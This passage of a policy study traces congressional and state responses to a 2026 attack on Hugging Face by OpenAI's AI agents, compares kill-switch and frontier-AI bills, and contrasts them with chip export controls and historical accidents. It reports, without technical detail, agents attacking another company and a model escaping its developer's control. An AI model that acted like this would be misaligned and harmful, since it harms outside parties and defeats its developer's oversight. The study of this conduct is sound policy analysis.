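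A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a crime such as a cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if he found such a risk imminent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge either in court.

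The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. It would require the largest developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it. Companies would also have to report incidents and keep records for investigators. Buchanan gives the thresholds and fines:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | AI revenue of at least $500 million a year |
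| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Generally those that used at least $100 million of computing power |
| Who can order a shutdown | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Fine for breaking the ordinary duties | Up to $1 million a day per violation | Up to $2 million a day |
| Fine for disobeying an order | Up to $10 million a day per violation | Up to $20 million a day |

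The two bills conflict over who should have the power to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce Department orders the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to another department. Trahan later said she wanted responsibility at Commerce, "out in the open", rather than inside the national security agencies. Competition between the ROTOR and ALERT Acts had delayed supporters of aviation safety by months, and supporters of AI safety were now also starting with two competing bills.

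### How much the bills owed to the attack

The attack had little influence on the FRONTIER Act. Most of the bill came from the June draft, and the file name of Trahan's summary is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward. The biggest change since June was to preemption. The new version would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would let them regulate how people use AI. That change responded to critics of the draft and was unrelated to the attack.

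The attack mattered more to the Kill Switch Act, at least as an argument. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, says OpenAI's model "went rogue" and that the bill addresses both this attack and the June episode with Anthropic. But two days is very little time to write a bipartisan bill and find sponsors, so Lieu and Moran had probably begun before OpenAI's admission. Politico had seen the text before they introduced it (*House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

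Neither bill fits the attack perfectly. A company can't shut down its agents for attacking someone until it knows about the attack, and OpenAI didn't know for about a week. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack because it had lost control of a model. But copying some data from Hugging Face fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary could have suspended the model only by finding that something far worse was about to happen.

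Because of the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, asked in August to fill a gap in the bill by adding language on containing models during testing (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If Congress had adopted it, the addition would have been a small counterpart to the new-drug section of 1938.

### Six quiet weeks

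Eight days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Cruz postponed the Senate Commerce Committee's meeting on AI bills. John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks, which the committee might have taken up.

The House moved no faster. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said of AI legislation, "I'm not sure if we'll get there before the election." As of 9 September, the bill's official history listed no action after its referral to committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

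Obernolte and Trahan had also divided the rest of their draft into smaller bills, because the original would have needed approval from as many as eight committees. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Further incidents did not speed up the legislation either. On 6 August Lieu said that more hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year (Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The August recess partly explains the delay, but nobody seems to have treated the attack as a reason to come back early.

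### A resignation revives the bills

In the week of 7 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts spread quickly on X. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, called him "correct" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10 percent.

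Dozens of members of Congress responded. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported a broader reaction than after earlier warnings, including comments from legislators who rarely talked about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of the House. Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff." *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, also linked the new concern to Coxon.

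The best-known AI event in Congress that autumn was therefore a researcher's resignation. His warning involved no new accident and, unlike the attack, was not proof that anything had gone wrong. But he could explain his fears in plain words, and he appeared to be giving up a good job to do so. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Journal that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before.

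The attack still mattered in September, because it made Coxon's warning more believable and gave members something concrete to investigate. On 9 September Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee he led was investigating it, and Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI his own questions. The same day Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Mike Lawler of New York, a Democrat and a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. They cited Hugging Face as an example of the danger, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

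No one can know whether Coxon would have had the same effect without the attack. But the order of events suggests that the attack was not enough on its own, since for seven weeks it had produced bills and letters but no sense that Congress had to act.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements that week too. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." In Kingdon's terms, OpenAI was acting as a policy entrepreneur. The Journal reported that OpenAI and other companies had at times privately warned against stricter rules while publicly welcoming regulation.

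Coxon's warning also drew suspicion from Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who shared posts questioning whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Opponents can discredit a person's warning by attacking the person's reputation. An accident is harder to discredit this way, because nobody could plausibly claim that OpenAI had invented an embarrassing attack by its own agents.

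### What the Senate negotiators wanted

The Senate bill advanced and stalled within a day. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce it the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By the next morning, disagreements over how far the bill should go had resurfaced (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier AI bill in 2023, and a committee had approved it in the previous Congress. The new draft went further. In Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist said it would impose a duty of care on AI developers, under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators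 had not agreed on how much power the government should have to stop a release. One idea was to let a company contest the decision in federal court.

The draft would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She was not part of the negotiations but had given the negotiators her views, and she could make it harder for Cruz to win Democratic votes.

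### "Hoax"

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, and so did Elon Musk. AI stocks fell around the world when markets opened on Monday.

That same Monday, 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had enough power over AI companies. Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would hand the lead to China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

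Some Republicans did not follow Trump. Thune said there was a way to "put guardrails around" the most serious threats without losing the race with China, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax". But Tillis wanted the industry to design the rules first, and he was about to retire. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal close to a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its weekly lunch.

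Ten representatives from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, wrote to House leaders that week to ask them to take up AI legislation immediately. They called the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "warning shots" and complained that the public depended on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Their letter ended, "The Congress may not receive another warning shot." Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess lasting until after the November election.

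### Two objections and an accord

Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the Senate's leaders for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced models (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried for something smaller, a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves. He thought an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably after it too (Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*), but he hoped nobody would object to the kill switch.

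On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Rand Paul objected, as he would to the Kids Online Safety Act two weeks later. Paul argued that the bill's requirement was so broad that it might cover search engines or software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but Kennedy declined because another study would cause more delay (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

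Three things happened on 29 September:

- Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said in Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- A Republican objection blocked a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.
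- Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The voluntary accord called for companies' own staff and outside auditors to assess safety, and it left room for later regulation. It gave reluctant members of Congress a measure to cite, much as the Interior Department's new rules had after Deepwater Horizon. Unlike those rules, which bound oil companies, the accord carried no penalty for companies that ignored it. The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so it cannot have caused their failure.

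### Polls, an election and a new version

The public was worried about AI, but the polls did not show support for any particular bill. In September 64 percent of Americans told the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing "too fast". In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which Lieu's office cited in July, 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down AI systems. That requirement is easy to support when the question doesn't mention its cost or whether a company or a government official would control the switch. Most people who want AI to slow down have probably never had to choose between a floor and a ceiling on state laws, the choice that divided Congress.

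Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because the question combined the two issues, that majority may include people who are angry about a data centre raising their electricity bills but don't care how OpenAI tests its agents.

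Trahan soon began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Politico reported that her new version would preempt only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In September he had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

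The summer's incidents may have contributed to the wider reporting duty, since the House letter had complained about companies choosing what to disclose. The change to preemption looks more like a result of the election. Advertisements had criticized Trahan over preemption since June, but she kept a form of it through the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the warnings from the companies' leaders. She dropped full preemption after her party won control of the House and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

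By 4 December several bills and drafts were circulating, but members of Congress still disagreed about preemption and what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Many other members wanted some combination of audits, incident reports and kill switches. The AI measures most likely to join a must-pass bill that month were limits on chip exports, which the attack had not prompted.

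### California's audit laws and Australia's inquiry

After the attack, California did pass two laws on independent checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September. One of them, signed on 9 September, was what Reuters described as the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. He signed it eight weeks after the attack and in the week of Coxon's resignation, so it would be easy to credit either event with the law.

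But California legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, about 17 months before the attack. SB 813 began as a plan for private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 as a register of AI auditors. At most, the attack made the last votes easier and opposition more awkward. OpenAI announced its support for the auditing law at about the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed it, too late to help it pass. The two laws are better evidence for the value of having a bill ready, and perhaps for how much easier it is to pass one when a single party controls the legislature and the governor's office.

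Australia had a breach of the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. This affected ordinary people more directly than the Hugging Face attack, because health records matter more to patients than a company's internal data, and a government is accountable for its own website. Australia's response included an inquiry, but that is closer to Hawley's investigation than to a new law, which limits the contrast with Washington.

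### What stopped the bills in Congress

Different people stopped different bills. A single objection blocked Kennedy's bill, and another blocked Warner's. Guthrie's committee had the FRONTIER Act but no evident plan to vote on it, and the Senate negotiators never finished their bill. The underlying causes were the president's opposition, a shortage of time and disagreements about preemption.

Preemption was the hardest of these problems to resolve. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought that both the large AI companies and the safety groups already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he was right, members could have agreed on much of what companies should do. But Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his party was "trying to get AI preemption" without heavy federal regulation, while many Democrats would accept preemption only in return for strong federal rules, or not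 at all. Either side could cite the attack to support its position. The senators also disagreed about how strict the federal rules should be, so settling preemption alone would not have ended the deadlock.

Trump's influence is hard to measure because he never had to veto anything. He had said he favoured kill switches, and Thune kept negotiating after the "hoax" posts. His opposition probably mattered most in the House, where Johnson controlled the floor and agreed with him. It also gave every Republican a reason to avoid a difficult vote on a bill that was unlikely to become law.

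The calendar is the weakest of the three explanations, although nearly everyone mentioned it. The House had less than a week to act between Coxon's resignation and its long recess. But in 2008 Congress finished passing the rail safety bill 19 days after the Chatsworth crash, also just before an election, because both chambers had already passed versions of it. In September 2026 no committee had approved the FRONTIER Act, and the Senate negotiators had not agreed on a text. Congress came back in November with several weeks left, but no frontier AI bill appears to have reached a vote by 4 December.

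The attack did not visibly change the position of anyone who could block a bill. Guthrie, Scalise, Johnson and Trump had little reason to fear voters' anger over an intrusion at a company that most Americans had probably never heard of. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, endorsed mandatory federal rules in September, but Trump was telling Republicans in Congress that the danger was invented.

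## AI bills that advanced without an accident

An AI law can pass without an accident. Congress did not pass a frontier AI bill after the attack on Hugging Face, but three states had enacted frontier AI laws before it. By December 2026, Congress was also close to limiting sales of AI chips to China after a scandal at the chip designer Nvidia, in which the main allegation was espionage and nobody had been hurt. These cases suggest what can take the place of an accident.

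### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

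No AI model had caused a disaster like that, so Wiener and his allies had to argue from what future models might do. In August 2024, Wiener weakened the bill to win over critics, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties for models that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi remained opposed.

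The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model used for sensitive tasks might be more dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so the lack of an accident was not his reason for rejecting the bill.

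He asked a group of experts to advise him instead. Their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. With no AI disaster to study, they drew on examples from other industries, including tobacco and oil companies that had known more about their products' dangers than they told the public.

Wiener used many of these ideas in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees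 who warn about catastrophic risks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed them. The remaining requirements were fairly close to what the largest developers already did voluntarily, since several had been publishing safety plans since 2023 or 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots were in the news by then, but SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and Newsom signed a separate law on chatbots two weeks later.

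### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and added a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

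Illinois's frontier safety bill, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Lori Trahan's office had already named it in June as one of the three state laws her federal draft would replace, so the attack cannot have influenced the bill.

These laws are good evidence that legislators can act on a danger before it has killed anyone, but weaker evidence that they will impose expensive duties without an accident. In both California and New York, the governor rejected or renegotiated the stricter bill and signed one that mostly requires disclosure by companies. Democrats also controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states, so the bills' sponsors did not need the bipartisan majority that a bill usually needs in the United States Senate.

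### A Republican bill that the White House opposed

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked at Google, proposed a similar law in 2026. His bill, HB 286, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. Companies would also have needed a child protection plan if their chatbots had a million monthly users and children could foreseeably access them.

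A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The White House's letter is the most likely reason the bill failed, although senators with other doubts may also have used it as an excuse. The White House has no formal role in a state legislature, but Utah's leaders belonged to the president's party and had little to gain from defying him. The bill failed despite its child protection plan, even though President Trump's December 2025 order had proposed leaving state child-safety laws alone.

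Republican voters do not seem to have held the dispute against Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5. The bill's failure is therefore better evidence of how party leaders respond to a president than of what the public wanted. An accident might have helped Fiefia, but only if it had made Utah's Senate leaders fear their voters more than the White House.

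### The chip bill that vanished in 2025

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. Supporters want to slow China's progress in AI and keep the chips away from its military. Nvidia argues that shutting it out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected market in which to improve.

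In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies a chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. The Senate passed it as part of its version of the annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill. According to the journalist Eastland, Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign to remove it, with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

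That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes this as the latest of several defeats for the China hawks in Congress. The hawks had bipartisan support and a bill that had passed one chamber, but the president sided with their main corporate opponent.

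### Three bills ready before the scandal

Members of Congress tried again with three separate bills, all of which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved by the end of April 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | House committee approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for a period and let Congress review other sales | 21 January |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported chips have gone | 26 March |
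| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | 22 April |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from the White House adviser David Sacks, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Its sponsor, the committee's Republican chair Brian Mast, modelled it on the reviews of foreign arms sales that Congress has conducted since 1976. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) argues that advanced chips should be treated the same way as arms because they can also shift military power.

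A smaller scandal had already helped the Chip Security Act. The week before the committee approved it, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the effort "new urgency". The full House still did not vote on the bill that spring.

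In July the sponsors got all three bills into the Senate's version of the defence authorisation. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries a statement from Banks, presents AI Overwatch as writing Trump's existing restrictions into law. Trump already opposed selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, so the ban on the best chips required a smaller concession from him than the GAIN AI Act had. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy condemned the plan at once.

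The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on it, citing Trump's military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. The House narrowly passed its own version eight days later, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. That version included a system for reporting AI incidents, but only for AI used by the Defense Department. The House voted the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, too soon for the attack to have inspired the provision.

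### The Nvidia scandal

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and the concern was that China might have used it to get chips or influence. The government had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China.

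These were still allegations in December. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November but later testified that he had never believed she was a spy. The Chinese government called the espionage claims unfounded, and Megaspeed said it followed the law. Nvidia's board opened an investigation. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to take him back.

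The reporting soon widened from Huang to the government. On 19 November Mast released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips made by Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese buyers. Some were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now considers Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by May, and Nvidia later said it no longer sent H200s to China. But the records let legislators argue that the problem was the administration's policy and not just one executive's judgment.

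On 1 December members of the House questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

The scandal fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event reasonably well. It was rare, became public suddenly, and revealed a possible harm to national security. But some policymakers had known about parts of it beforehand. The Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years, and Mint, a business newspaper, reports that the secretaries of state and the treasury were the first to alert Trump to it. The news therefore added to an argument already under way inside the government.

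### The agreement of 3 December

The sponsors of all three bills soon called on Congress to keep them in the final defence bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep them in, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits very likely.

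Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Huang on television. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little.

By 4 December the negotiators had not released the final defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. Its reported contents were:

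- **Chip sales:** A ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A version that circulated in November would have made a ban permanent.
- **Remote access:** Limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.
- **Tracking:** A way to check the location or inventory of exported chips.
- **Chipmaking equipment:** A period of negotiation with allies, after which the United States would impose controls on their companies itself. Those companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier text would have banned it outright.

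Agreement among leaders counts for more in a must-pass bill than in an ordinary one, though the measures still have to pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The article appeared on the day Scott gave his approval, so that estimate may already be too low.

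Some of the measures address the scandal much better than others. Tracking could make it harder for a customer to divert chips, and the limits on remote access target companies that rent out computing power in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Match Act has little to do with Megaspeed because it mainly affects chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron.

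The Match Act is also the most disputed of the three. The Dutch government and the European Commission asked Washington to drop it, and Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* argues that they were right. China uses some of the same machines to make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, and it already gets over a quarter of its chipmaking tools from local suppliers, up from less than a tenth in 2021. Supporters answer that without new machines China will struggle to make enough advanced chips of its own. An affair between an American executive and a suspected spy doesn't show which side is right, just as thalidomide didn't show whether other drugs worked.

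### Who lost influence

The scandal weakened the people who had blocked the earlier bill. Nvidia had defeated the GAIN AI Act because the president listened to Huang and Huang could present the company as a loyal guardian of American technology. In November 2026 legislators could ask why they should trust the company's assurances about its customers. At the Senate hearing Huang said that American companies should get the highest-end chips, and Banks asked him why he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" a year earlier. Nvidia also announced that it would require some overseas customers to use software that tracks the location of its chips, although an industry group it belongs to had called such tracking untested.

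The Hugging Face attack in July embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI was not what stood in the way of a frontier AI law. The attack did not make Trump or the House leaders who could stop such a law look careless or compromised. If it had revealed that a House leader had ignored warnings about OpenAI, it might have had an effect more like the Nvidia scandal's.

Trump stood by Huang, although several of Trump's allies in Congress said he had been wrong to help Huang return. Mint reports that the White House then signalled support for some of the chip measures. This was a real change from 2025 but not a complete reversal, because administration officials had been giving technical help on the AI Overwatch Act since January.

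Government action did less to relieve the pressure for a law than it had after Deepwater Horizon. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. But legislators were accusing the department of approving too many sales and investigating Megaspeed too slowly, so its new rules were a poor argument against a law.

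### Advantages that had nothing to do with the scandal

The chip bills had advanced much further than the frontier AI bills. They had passed committee votes by April and were included in the Senate's defence bill by July, more than three months before the scandal broke. *Not all America's new chip curbs* says that bills like these had stalled for more than a year until the scandal. That exaggerates the delay, since Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act only in December 2025. The FRONTIER Act had not received a committee vote when the Hugging Face attack was in the news, and in November Trahan was rewriting it without Obernolte's agreement.

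Concern about competition with China also made chip restrictions easier to advance. Johnson had argued in September that a moratorium on AI would hand the lead to China. Someone who believes that has equally good reasons to oppose slowing American developers and to keep chips from Chinese ones. The concern that helped block one kind of AI law therefore helped the other, without anyone having to change their mind about how dangerous AI is.

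Preemption did not come up either. The federal government controls exports, so California had no chip export law for Congress to override. Members could vote for the AI Overwatch Act without deciding who should regulate AI companies domestically, the question that had divided supporters of the FRONTIER Act since June.

The election's effect is harder to separate from the scandal's, because Democrats won both chambers five days after the first *New York Times* report. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* credits both with giving the bills momentum. After the election, Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms in December instead of leaving them to a Democratic Congress. They had the same reason to settle the terms of frontier AI legislation, but no committee had approved a text.

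The best evidence that the scandal itself mattered is the difference between two rounds of the same negotiation. In both 2025 and 2026, the Senate's version of the defence bill included chip controls that Nvidia opposed. Negotiators removed them at the last stage in 2025, but three bills survived that stage in 2026. A better-prepared coalition and the election may account for some of the difference. But both parties' leaders supported the bills within weeks of the scandal, and most of the House Republicans who agreed to them would still be in office in January. Without the scandal, it is hard to explain why the leaders moved so quickly.

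## What separates accidents that produced laws from those that did not

The table compares thirteen accidents, or pairs of similar accidents, from 1937 to 2026. The time to a federal law runs from the day the public learned of the accident, which for thalidomide means the American news reports of July 1962.

| Accident | Victims | Could people trace the harm? | Bill ready? | Main obstacle | Time to a federal law | What passed |
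|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 100 dead | Yes | Yes, since 1933 | A House committee chair | 8 months | Safety review of new drugs |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Over 10,000 abroad, up to 17 in the US | Yes | Yes, on drug prices | The drug industry and its allies | 3 months | Proof that drugs work, rules for trials |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None proven | Disputed | No | A divided Congress | 15 months | Small changes in a budget law |
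| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Wildlife and coastline | Yes | Yes, since 1975 | House support for preemption | 17 months | Oil Pollution Act |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 dead | Yes | Yes, passed by both chambers | One senator's objection | 34 days | Mandatory train control |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 dead, Gulf coast | Yes | No | 41 senators | About 2 years | Money for the Gulf states |
| Equifax, 2017 | 148 million people's data | Rarely | Yes, since 2009 | Dispute over preemption | 8 months | Free credit freezes |
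| Uber and Cruise, 2018 and 2023 | 1 dead, 1 injured | Yes | Yes, to loosen rules | A few senators | None | Nothing |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Drivers without fuel | Yes | No | Dispute over who must report | 10 months | Reporting of cyberattacks |
| School deepfakes, 2023 | Girls at two schools | Yes | An older proposal | No determined opponent | 19 months | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Chatbot deaths, 2024 and 2025 | Two teenagers in the best-known cases | Disputed | No | Rival bills | None by December 2026 | State laws only |
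| Potomac collision, 2025 | 67 dead | Yes | No | The Pentagon's allies, rival bills | None by December 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | One company | Yes | A draft | The president and House leaders | None by December 2026 | Nothing yet |

Congress placed substantial new duties on companies or individuals after six of these accidents: the elixir, thalidomide, the Exxon Valdez, Chatsworth, Colonial Pipeline and the school deepfakes. After Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and Equifax, it passed either a minor law or one that did little about the cause. It has passed nothing in response to the other four.

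### Number of deaths

Congress does not seem to respond mainly to the number of deaths. Nobody died when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, yet the Oil Pollution Act that followed was one of the most demanding laws in the table. Colonial Pipeline and the school deepfakes also led to laws without killing anyone. The Potomac collision has not yet produced a law, although it killed more than twice as many people as Chatsworth, which did.

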